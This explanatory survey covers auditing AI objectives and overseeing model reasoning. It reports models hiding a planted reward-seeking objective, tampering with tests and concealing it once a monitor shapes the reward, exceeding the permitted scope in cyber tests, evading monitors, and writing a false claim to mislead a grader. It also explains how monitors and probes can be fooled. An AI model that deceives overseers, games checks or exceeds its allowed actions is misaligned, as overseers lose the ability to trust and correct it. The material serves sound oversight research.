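The network draws paths starting from both the boxes and the targets. With each round of computation, the paths grow by a few squares, going straight where they can and turning when they meet an obstacle. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so another route can replace it. When the researchers forced the negative numbers at one wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher activation suppresses the other.

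The researchers found plans and part of a transition model, which is the network's representation of what each move does. The network's parameters encode where a push will take a box and rule out some impossible moves. The researchers also found that the activations help determine which route the network takes, somewhat like a value function.

However, these activations don't match the training reward. The reward penalizes every extra step, but the activations include no penalty for length. The network usually chooses short routes because they join up sooner. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly drawn routes, one of 13 steps and one of 7, with two squares missing from each. Both reached the target, but the network chose the longer one because its activations were stronger. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one was missing two, the network chose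 the short one.

Inside this network there is only a race that short routes usually win, though an observer of its ordinary games would probably think it wants short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues say the network shows that mesa-optimisers exist, and that its learned value function differs from the training reward in a harmless way. The conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, also call it a mesa-optimiser but describe its value function more cautiously, as "sort of a value function".

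The study is strong evidence that ordinary training can produce planning that researchers can trace, but weaker evidence for an objective that an overseer could read separately. The attraction to targets comes from the parameters that read the board, while the tendency to take short routes comes from how plans grow. The mechanism that chooses between routes has its own biases, such as a slight preference for pushing down over pushing right when routes are otherwise equal. Whether this counts as an explicitly represented objective depends on how strictly we read Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

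### How far the Sokoban result reaches

The network learned on grids of 10 by 10 squares with four boxes. Its planning still works on some larger grids if researchers replace the final part of the network, which accepts only the original size. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on 484 levels that were both taller and wider, and the network solved 64. On simple zigzag mazes, it succeeded up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on every larger one, however long it ran.

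The later work traces this failure to activations that fade as a path gets longer, because training never required very long paths. Making certain parameters 20% larger let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. The researchers used their explanation to repair the failure, which is a good sign that they understood the mechanism. But larger increases could trap the plan in a loop, with activations elsewhere changing almost at random.

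Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four other networks that they trained separately, though all had the same design and played the same game. They couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the main network. They also couldn't explain what determines when it leaves one box to work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes its plan.

The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, a language model that is tiny by current standards. Its design also made plans unusually easy to find, because each channel is a map of the board and the researchers could look at which squares had high numbers. A language model deciding how to repair a program has no such map, and its options may have nothing to do with positions in space. The study shows that some networks plan internally, but it doesn't show how common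 this is or whether the same methods would find a language model's objective.

### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Researchers have tried to find objectives in language models too. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group trained a model to pursue an objective and asked four other teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

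The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its planted objective was to get high scores from the reward models that grade a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the model that reward models really make these mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them.

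The model went on to exploit mistakes that it had only read about, which is the main evidence that it had learned an objective and not just a set of habits. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models scored them highly, so the best explanation for the new behaviours is that it was trying to get a high score. It readily admitted this at first, so the researchers also trained it to hide its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

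All four teams could question the model, and three also received a representative sample of its training data. After the teams had investigated freely for a while, the organisers told them one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list any other bad behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with training data succeeded, and the one without it failed. The successful teams found the small part of the data that described the reward models' mistakes. They could then read the full list there, or prompt the model for everything it had learned about the subject.

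The teams found this data in several ways. Some noticed odd answers, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When they asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, it answered 8.5 out of 10. They also wrote the start of a supposedly private note for the model to continue, and some of its continuations described avoiding any mention of reward models.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into features that are easier to interpret. The researcher gave the model text about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. Some led to the training data about reward models.

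An ordinary search of the training data for text with a similar meaning worked just as well as the features, which Anthropic at first thought had uncovered knowledge the model did not disclose. The features were more useful when the researchers started from an actual behaviour, such as the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the data for text similar to that recipe found only recipes. But the features active while the model wrote it included some about the reward models' mistakes, and switching these on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

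The researchers also found that the model concealed information less reliably outside its usual role as the assistant. When it wrote both sides of a conversation, the user's lines sometimes revealed things that the assistant's lines did not. Having it narrate the assistant's thoughts drew out the information more effectively. With no prompt, it revealed information about the reward models' mistakes in 2.4% of the texts it wrote.

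Anthropic warns that this last figure results from how it trained the model, and would have been close to zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training data. One reader of the announcement argued more broadly that if a bad objective developed during reinforcement learning, there might be no documents describing it, and many of the methods might fail. A researcher on the project agreed that the documents were plausibly quite important to every technique the team had studied.

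Three successes out of four are therefore weak evidence about the odds of finding an objective that nobody planted. The only team without training data failed, and one failure isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Access to the data may have mattered more than the method. But the experiment shows that auditors can find an objective that a model's answers don't reveal, and can use the model's internals to connect that objective to particular behaviour.

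### Grading an audit without an answer key

Anthropic could check the teams' reports because it knew what it had planted. Nobody has that knowledge of an objective that arises by itself. If one team reports that a coding agent's objective is to get its checker's approval and another reports that the agent has a set of bad habits, the developers can't look up which is right. If a third team finds no objective, it may have missed one, or there may be none.

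Auditors could still compare their explanations by testing the predictions that follow from them. Suppose they suspect that a model adds chocolate to recipes to get a high score from reward models. They could teach it that reward models have started to penalise chocolate. If they are right, the model should stop adding chocolate even though nobody trained it to stop. If adding chocolate is just a habit, the model will probably continue. The auditors could also tell the model about a new mistake that reward models make and see whether it starts to exploit that mistake.

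For oversight, the question "What is its objective?" has a determinate answer when one account of the system's aim keeps predicting its behaviour correctly, both in situations the auditors didn't use to produce the account and after the system's beliefs or abilities change. Accounts that predict the same behaviour in all these cases can count as the same answer, so the auditors needn't choose between a reward and its mirror image, or between rewards that differ only by a potential.

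By this standard, the tic-tac-toe program that uses minimax has a clear objective, because if you change its rule for what counts as winning, it will search for moves that win under the new rule. The model in Anthropic's audit also meets the standard fairly well, since its supposed objective explained behaviour that its trainers hadn't rewarded. The Sokoban network meets it only partly. "Get the boxes onto the targets" explains most of what it does, but "take the shortest route" stops explaining its behaviour when the researchers give a longer route an advantage.

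A coding agent might have no objective to recover. It could hard-code tests when it sees certain file names, make careful repairs in other projects, and copy whatever style it finds in the rest. Its developers might change one habit and find that the others stay the same. The most accurate account of the agent would then be a list of its habits, and summarizing them as a desire for approval would lead to wrong predictions.

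An agent with no objective could still be dangerous, and there is still an answer to whether it will fake a repair when the checker is switched off. Narrow questions like this are also easier to test, because people can agree before the audit on what a faked repair looks like.

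## Does the readable reasoning drive the behaviour?

An overseer who grades a chain of thought hopes to correct the process that produced the answer. This works if the model reaches its answer through the steps it writes down. If the model first computes the answer in its activations and then writes plausible steps to match, grading the steps may improve them without changing how the model reaches its answer.

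Faithfulness and monitorability are easy to confuse. Suppose a coding agent writes that 1900 was a leap year because it is divisible by 4, and this belief causes its faulty repair. The reasoning is faithful, but an overseer who doesn't know the calendar rule won't notice the mistake. Now suppose the agent adds special cases for the checker's three test dates and writes that they will make the program faster. The explanation is false, but an overseer can still catch the cheating from the mention of special cases.

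Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other. They ran one experiment in which a monitor fails and another in which a monitor succeeds. (A monitor is whoever or whatever reads a system's reasoning or actions to detect a particular behaviour.)

### A jury that fails with the answer in hand

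In the experiment where the monitor fails, DeepSeek-14B, a small reasoning model, checks 200 pieces of code for security flaws. It has to classify any flaw it finds and decide whether an attacker could exploit it.

Li and colleagues fed the model's own reasoning back to it and trained probes on the resulting activations to detect whether the reasoning contained certain steps, such as identifying a flaw. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are weak evidence about faithfulness, because the model had just read the text and a classifier that saw only the text did about as well.

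Changing the activations gave better evidence. The researchers took the direction that one probe used to detect when the model had identified a flaw, and held the activations at their average along that direction while the model worked. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same with each of five random directions. In 13 of the 27 cases where the reasoning had originally identified a flaw, it no longer did. The internal state that accompanies the written step therefore seems to affect the verdict, though the effect fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051).

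The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models. Each juror saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and the jury labelled the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. It agreed with the human label 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have agreed 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this rule on the reasoning of two larger models. Across the three models whose reasoning it judged, it labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Stricter instructions made it label almost no analyses as correct.

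In one case, DeepSeek-14B's output incorrectly stated that null characters inside a string would make a program set aside too little memory, because the function that measures the string would stop at the first null character while the functions that copy it would continue. All of these functions stop at the first null character, so there was enough room. The jurors unanimously accepted the explanation, but both human experts rejected it.

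The task was hard for people too, but the two experts still agreed with each other at 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The jury agreed with each expert at about 0.15. Newer models may make better jurors, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

The paper concludes only that a monitor's failure doesn't prove the reasoning unfaithful. It doesn't claim to have shown that the reasoning was faithful throughout. Developers who treat a monitor's failure as proof might train models to write longer explanations when the problem was the monitor.

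### A monitor that doesn't need the reasoning

In the other experiment, DeepSeek-14B answers 398 multiple-choice questions, each in several versions. One version adds that an expert endorses a wrong answer. For example, the model correctly said that a speech by Pope Urban II about Jerusalem concerned pilgrimage. When the question mentioned a "Stanford professor" who favoured the reconstruction of trade routes, the model switched to that answer. It didn't switch when the user suggested the same answer as a personal opinion.

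The model chose the expert's wrong answer on 112 questions. It had answered 48 of these correctly without the hint, so the hint plausibly caused those errors. A monitor then judged 22 cases, including 11 where the hint had changed the model's answer, and classified all of them correctly.

This perfect score is weak evidence about the reasoning. The monitor also saw the correct answer, and every changed case ended in the expert's answer while every unchanged case ended in the correct one. A rule that ignored the reasoning would also have got all 22 right.

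Li and colleagues also looked for the part of the network that carried the expert's influence. They copied activations from a run without the hint into a run with it, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct answer came back. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model favours the correct answer over the expert's answer. The share restored is:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

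Suppose the margin is 4 without the hint and −2 with it, and copying some activations raises it from −2 to 1. Then $R$ is 3/6, so copying restored half of the lost margin. If those activations carried the expert's influence, copying them should restore more on questions where the model had switched than on those where it hadn't.

The researchers ran seven such tests. They found a promising difference in an initial scan, but it disappeared when they tested the selected activations again and on new cases. The influence may be spread across the network, or the methods may be too weak to find it, so the results don't show that the written reasoning was unfaithful.

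Li and colleagues would let a university use this monitor to flag similar answers swayed by false authority, but wouldn't let the university show students the reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer. They didn't test whether the answer depended on the written reasoning. Researchers could test this by editing the reasoning or cutting it short and seeing whether the answer changes.

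### Hints that models leave out

Researchers often use hints to test faithfulness because they know what changed the answer. If a model changes its answer only when the question contains a hint, a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025) used this method and found that models don't always mention the hints they use.

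Li and colleagues found that 73% of the chains of thought they examined referred to the expert's opinion. The set was small and chosen for the tests on activations, so this isn't a general rate. A mention of the opinion also doesn't show how it affected the answer. A model might write that it considered and rejected the professor's view, then choose the professor's answer and give other reasons for it.

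In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained "explainer" models to predict whether removing a hint would change another model's answer, and what the new answer would be. They checked each prediction by removing the hint, not by judging whether the explanation sounded plausible. Qwen models predicted better than Llama models overall, but each was better at predicting its own answers than the other's. Such an explainer is a separately trained copy, so its accuracy doesn't make the original model's chain of thought any more faithful.

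A model can also write down a relevant consideration and then not act on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether it attacked anything outside the permitted targets. In a subset of runs likely to provoke such attacks, Astra always considered the permitted scope in its reasoning but still often exceeded it.

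Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute doesn't yet know whether that thought affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the results are much less alarming, but reading its reasoning can't establish whether this is the case. In earlier incidents, other developers' models went out of scope after wrongly writing that parts of a real environment were simulated.

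### When a model has to write things down

Written reasoning should be more useful to an overseer when the model can't do the task without it. Emmons and colleagues distinguished reasoning that rationalises an answer from reasoning that the model needs to compute one. Their 2025 paper is titled after its result, *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*. A model that needs forty lines to plan a complicated deception has to write the plan somewhere a monitor can read it, but it may not need to write anything to decide whether to open a file.

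OpenAI measures monitorability by how much of a model's misbehaviour a monitor catches. One monitor reads only the task and the chain of thought, another reads the actions and outputs without the chain of thought, and a third reads everything. In practice, OpenAI uses the third on Astra.

In these evaluations, Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of earlier models. Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating when it misbehaved, and letting monitors see its actions as well didn't fully make up for this. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection.

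OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside text about something else, and therefore thinks the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. That is reassuring only if such misbehaviour is simple, but Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

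The fall in monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. OpenAI had Astra and Sol redo 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation, and its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. If both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than half its rate for Sol. Such a large gap seems unlikely for serious cases such as deleting data, which OpenAI says a monitor can often recognise from the action alone. It is more plausible when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because its actions can look like honest failure.

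Outside evaluators also may not see the reasoning. Apollo Research had no access to Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Some developers release a summary instead, and Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove the hesitations and corrections that a monitor needs.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. Researchers have several methods for turning activations into words, and each can fail in a different way.

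### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Anthropic usually starts with a copy of the model it wants to study. Researchers run the original on some text, record its activations, insert them into the copy in place of ordinary words, and train the copy to answer questions about them.

The training needs examples with known answers. In some, the original model has instructions to act in a certain way, for example like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how it will behave. In others, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether it expresses a positive sentiment. The oracle also learns to predict the words that came before or after the point where the researchers recorded the activation. This task needs no labels, so researchers can produce as much data as they like.

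To test the oracles, Anthropic used models with secrets the researchers already knew. One had learned to give clues to a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers took its activations just before it replied and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracle often succeeded on such tests, even though its training used activations only from the original model, before anyone taught it a secret.

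The main weakness is that the oracle can make inferences the model hasn't made. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has detected several facts about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle asked about the user's nationality might infer it from those facts, or just guess, and report the answer as the model's belief.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that the answers depended on wording and were sometimes made up. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by about 10%. When asked about a response to a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle produced a confident but made-up story about memorable brand names. The researchers think their narrow training data probably made these failures worse.

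An oracle that reports what the activations contain and one that makes sensible guesses could do equally well in training, which is the same problem as with the "reporter" in the story of the guarded diamond. Testing oracles on known secrets helps to tell the two apart, but only for the kinds of secrets that researchers think to plant.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for known answers by checking whether an activation can be rebuilt from its description. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

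Let $h$ be the original activation, $z$ the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ the rebuilt activation. Training tries to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The researchers compare this error with the error from using the average activation $\bar{h}$ every time:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2\right]}$$

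A score of 0 means the descriptions don't help at all, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained them on ordinary summaries of text and then limited how far they could drift from that starting point. They also paraphrased the finished descriptions, rearranged their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse on these versions, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning.

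Some descriptions led to findings that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker early on, so the researchers searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with answers in their original languages.

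Editing a description can also test whether it captures something that affects behaviour. In one experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in the instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

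This is good evidence that an unwritten consideration drove the answer, at least on that prompt. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward and didn't recur when the researchers tried the prompt through Anthropic's public service.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One included the claim that a text about Korean historical records mentioned a particular royal chronicle, which the text never named. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several points in the text were more likely to be true. The researchers could measure these errors because they had the text, but they have no record of the model's thinking, so they can't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about it.

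### An unspoken belief about being tested

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic used these autoencoders to look for suspicions that the model hadn't written down. One test checks whether the model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe, Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

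To measure this more widely, the researchers described the activations at 50 random points in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. By this measure, awareness appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed the suspicion in writing.

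A rule that needs only one hit in 50 is sensitive to small errors. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the rest, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake:

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$$

The comparison with real use gives a similar figure. The method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly check what Opus 4.6 believed, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief. They strengthened or weakened an internal direction associated with being tested, and the measured awareness rose or fell as expected. They also rewrote test questions to look more like requests from real users. Measured awareness then fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

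These results make it likely that the method detects something real, but the percentages aren't reliable estimates of how often the model suspects a test. On the blackmail test as a whole, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, apparently because the 50 random points often missed the relevant passage.

Written suspicions are common in some models. Apollo Research found them in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that even these high counts can miss some suspicions.

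### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) read activations without training another model to interpret them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. It is named after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

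A language model processes each word fragment through a series of layers. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ the activation in the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The lens uses the average effect of one on the other:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Averaging over many positions in a thousand texts removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its effect on the last layer, and the model's output stage converts that estimate into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words show what the model is ready to produce text about, even if it never does.

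For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the phrase nor the answer. When they replaced the part of the activation associated with "spider" with the part associated with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

In the same test on 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, replacing that step produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the middle step took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer. This suggests that the model was using the animal to work out the number of legs, and that the "ant" direction's effect didn't come only from some of the answer "6" already being in it.

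The lens can show several steps in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49. An overseer could check these steps much as they would check written working.

But the lens misses a lot of what the model uses. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it evidently had information about the language that the replacement didn't change.

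In another experiment, the model broke its lines at about the right width without any number appearing in the lens. When the researchers asked the model how many characters were in the line, numbers appeared. So if some information doesn't appear in the lens, an overseer can't conclude that the model isn't using it. If a coding agent had learned to hard-code tests automatically, the lens might show no sign of it.

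The lens also works with individual word fragments, so it can miss ideas that take a phrase to express. Its readings in roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Even a clear reading is a list of words without grammar. If "manipulation" appears while a model reads an email, the model might be planning to manipulate someone or recognising that the sender is trying to manipulate it.

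### Steps, beliefs and aims

These tools can sometimes let an overseer judge a step that the model didn't write down. The Jacobian lens does this best, because Gurnee and colleagues can replace a step and see whether the answer changes as predicted. If a model said that the animal that spins webs has six legs, and the lens showed "ant", the overseer would know which step to correct without any written reasoning. The clearest examples so far are short questions with a known middle step, which are much simpler than deciding how to repair a large program.

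Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are better suited to beliefs, such as who the user is or whether a situation is a test. Their reports suggest where to look, but are too unreliable to be used alone to grade individual steps. Autoencoders also need a lot of computation, since they use about 500 word fragments to describe one activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every point in a transcript longer than about ten thousand fragments, so an overseer of a long task would have to choose which parts to read. Training a model on such reports would create further problems, even if the reports were accurate at first.

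Sometimes an overseer can give the right mark without knowing the hidden reasoning. During training, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was told not to use macros (shortcuts that run a set of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its script saying it hadn't. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead a grader, a purpose the model's written output never mentioned. An overseer who read the script could mark the step wrong without knowing this, but the possible motive matters for predicting what the model will do when a false declaration is harder to spot.

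The two coding agents write identical steps, so detecting a hidden reason could also help an overseer tell them apart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool detects thoughts about pleasing the checker in 60% of the approval-seeking agent's repairs and 20% of the other agent's. By Bayes' rule, one such detection would triple the odds that the agent is the approval-seeker. But measuring these rates would require agents whose objectives were already known. If the tool reported such thoughts whenever a task mentioned a checker, whether or not they were present, it would report them equally often for both agents, and a detection wouldn't change the odds.

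A model's aims are harder to read than its reasoning steps or beliefs. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to hide it. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to deception, which might suggest such a plan, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. A separate method supported part of their account by showing that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied more on its own result than on the calculator's.

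Even an accurate reading of what a model is trying to do in one task wouldn't establish that it has a lasting objective. Autoencoders have helped auditing agents identify the planted objective in Anthropic's test model without access to its training data. But that model had learned a description of its own behaviour, which the autoencoders could bring out. A model with an unplanted objective might lack such a description.

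## What happens when the reasoning is trained on?

An overseer who reads a chain of thought and raises an alarm leaves the model unchanged. If the overseer's verdict also counts towards the reward, training changes the model to get better verdicts. Developers can likewise use a probe just to watch a model, or they can train the model to improve the probe's score. A good score after such training is weaker evidence of good behaviour, because training may have improved the score without improving the behaviour.

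### Better reasoning or better hiding

The approval-seeking coding agent can serve as an example again, with a checker that tests only three dates. Some repairs are honest. In others, the agent hard-codes the answers for those dates, and at first its chain of thought openly describes this plan. The developers then add a monitor that reads the reasoning. The agent now earns a reward of 1 if its repair passes the tests and the monitor detects no cheating, and 0 otherwise.

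The agent attempts each job many times, with some random variation in what it writes. Honest repairs that pass and cheats that the monitor misses earn the same reward, so training makes both more likely. The monitor might miss a cheat because the agent called the three dates "known edge cases" or wrote nothing about them.

Suppose a share $c$ of the attempts cheat, and cheating always passes the tests. The monitor misses a share $m$ of the cheats. The other attempts are honest, and a share $s$ of those pass. If the monitor raises no false alarms, then:

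$$\frac{\text{rewarded cheats}}{\text{rewarded honest repairs}} = \frac{c\,m}{(1-c)\,s}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that half the attempts cheat and the monitor misses 4% of the cheats. If 40% of honest repairs pass, training rewards ten honest repairs for every undetected cheat. If the bug is so hard that only 1% of honest repairs pass, training rewards four undetected cheats for every honest repair, even though the monitor is just as accurate.

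More training can also lead an agent to cheat more, even if most of the early rewards went to honest work. Once the agent has a way of cheating that the monitor always misses, this method earns the reward every time, while honest repair earns it only 40% of the time, so further training favours the hidden cheating. The developers could stop training early, or fix the checker so that cheating no longer earns the reward.

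It is harder for a model to hide its plan if it needs to write the plan down or has little control over what it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this lack of control as reassuring. But training can teach a model to leave something out of its written reasoning even if the model never decides to hide it.

### A monitor in the reward

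Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. The model often wrote down what it was about to do, so a weaker language model that read its reasoning could catch much of the cheating.

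The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training brought some real improvement. With more, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention, and the monitor no longer detected the cheating. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, even if keeping the reasoning readable means giving up some improvement in behaviour.

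The experiment shows that obfuscation can happen in a leading developer's model without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how little pressure is enough to cause it, or whether it would also happen on tasks where honest work succeeds nearly as often as cheating.

There is also a positive reason not to train on the reasoning. Developers already train a model's answers to look acceptable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the reasoning may therefore contain information that training discourages in the answers, such as an intention to misbehave. If developers also grade the reasoning for good intentions, they may lose that information.

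### Training on answers alone

Rewarding only the final answer still affects the reasoning, since training reinforces whatever reasoning led to rewarded answers. Habits can also spread from the answer to the reasoning, because the same network produces both. A model that is rewarded for tactful, confident answers may begin to reason in the same style.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that something like this has happened at Anthropic. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought), he guesses that Anthropic's models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He thinks the main cause is that Anthropic's models don't clearly separate thinking from answering. They sometimes think in the answer itself, where graders can see it.

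OpenAI tracked monitorability in o3 and GPT-5.1 during training. According to its paper *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, reinforcement learning at the scale of leading models didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully on average. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, the chains of thought got shorter during training and monitorability fell.

Such tasks become more common as models improve. Astra fits this pattern, though OpenAI's tests don't establish why its reasoning is harder to monitor. Developers can recover some monitorability by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. It can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

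### Teaching a model to report its working answer

Training can also make reasoning easier to oversee if it teaches the model to report something instead of rewarding it for looking good. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) wanted a model to output its current answer while still reasoning.

The researchers interrupted a model after each step of its reasoning and made it answer immediately. Whenever this answer differed from the previous one, they inserted it into the reasoning at that point, after a special marker. Two other markers showed whether the model would carry on thinking or stop. They then trained the model to imitate these edited transcripts. Prompting alone hadn't produced the behaviour, and neither had reinforcement learning.

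The training didn't make the models worse at their tasks. Qwen3-8B went from 62.5% to 69.2% on the 2025 AIME mathematics problems. The clearest safety result came from a grid game in which the model has to reach objects while avoiding hazards such as water or lava. A simple rule-based monitor checked each move the model announced. If the final move was unsafe, the monitor substituted the latest safe one. It recovered a safe move in 80% of the cases where the reasoning would otherwise have ended in an unsafe one, and the success rate rose from 46% to 96%.

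That result depends on rules that identify danger almost perfectly, which is possible on a small grid. Language models struggled to do the monitor's job. The markers were also unreliable as controls. When the researchers forced the marker for further thinking on the mathematics problems, the models followed it only about a third of the time.

Cui and colleagues copied the model's interrupted answers whether they were right or wrong, so training did not reward the model for misreporting them. But if developers later penalised the model for announcing unsafe moves, it could score better by announcing fewer while still making them at the end.

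### Two ways to train on a probe

Developers can use a probe in training in two ways. Let $y$ be a text that the model writes and $h_\theta(y)$ the model's activations on that text, which depend on the parameters $\theta$. The probe uses these activations to estimate the probability $q(h_\theta(y))$ that the model is cheating.

The most direct way to lower the score is to pass gradients through the probe:

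$$\nabla_\theta\, q(h_\theta(y)) = \frac{\partial q}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{\partial h_\theta(y)}{\partial \theta}$$

This gradient shows how to change the parameters so that the probe gives the same text a lower score. The model can go on writing the same cheat while its activations shift just enough for the probe to miss it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a 2026 forum post, argues that training will usually have this result. Cheating may involve much of the network, but the probe measures only a single direction in the activations, which is easy to rotate.

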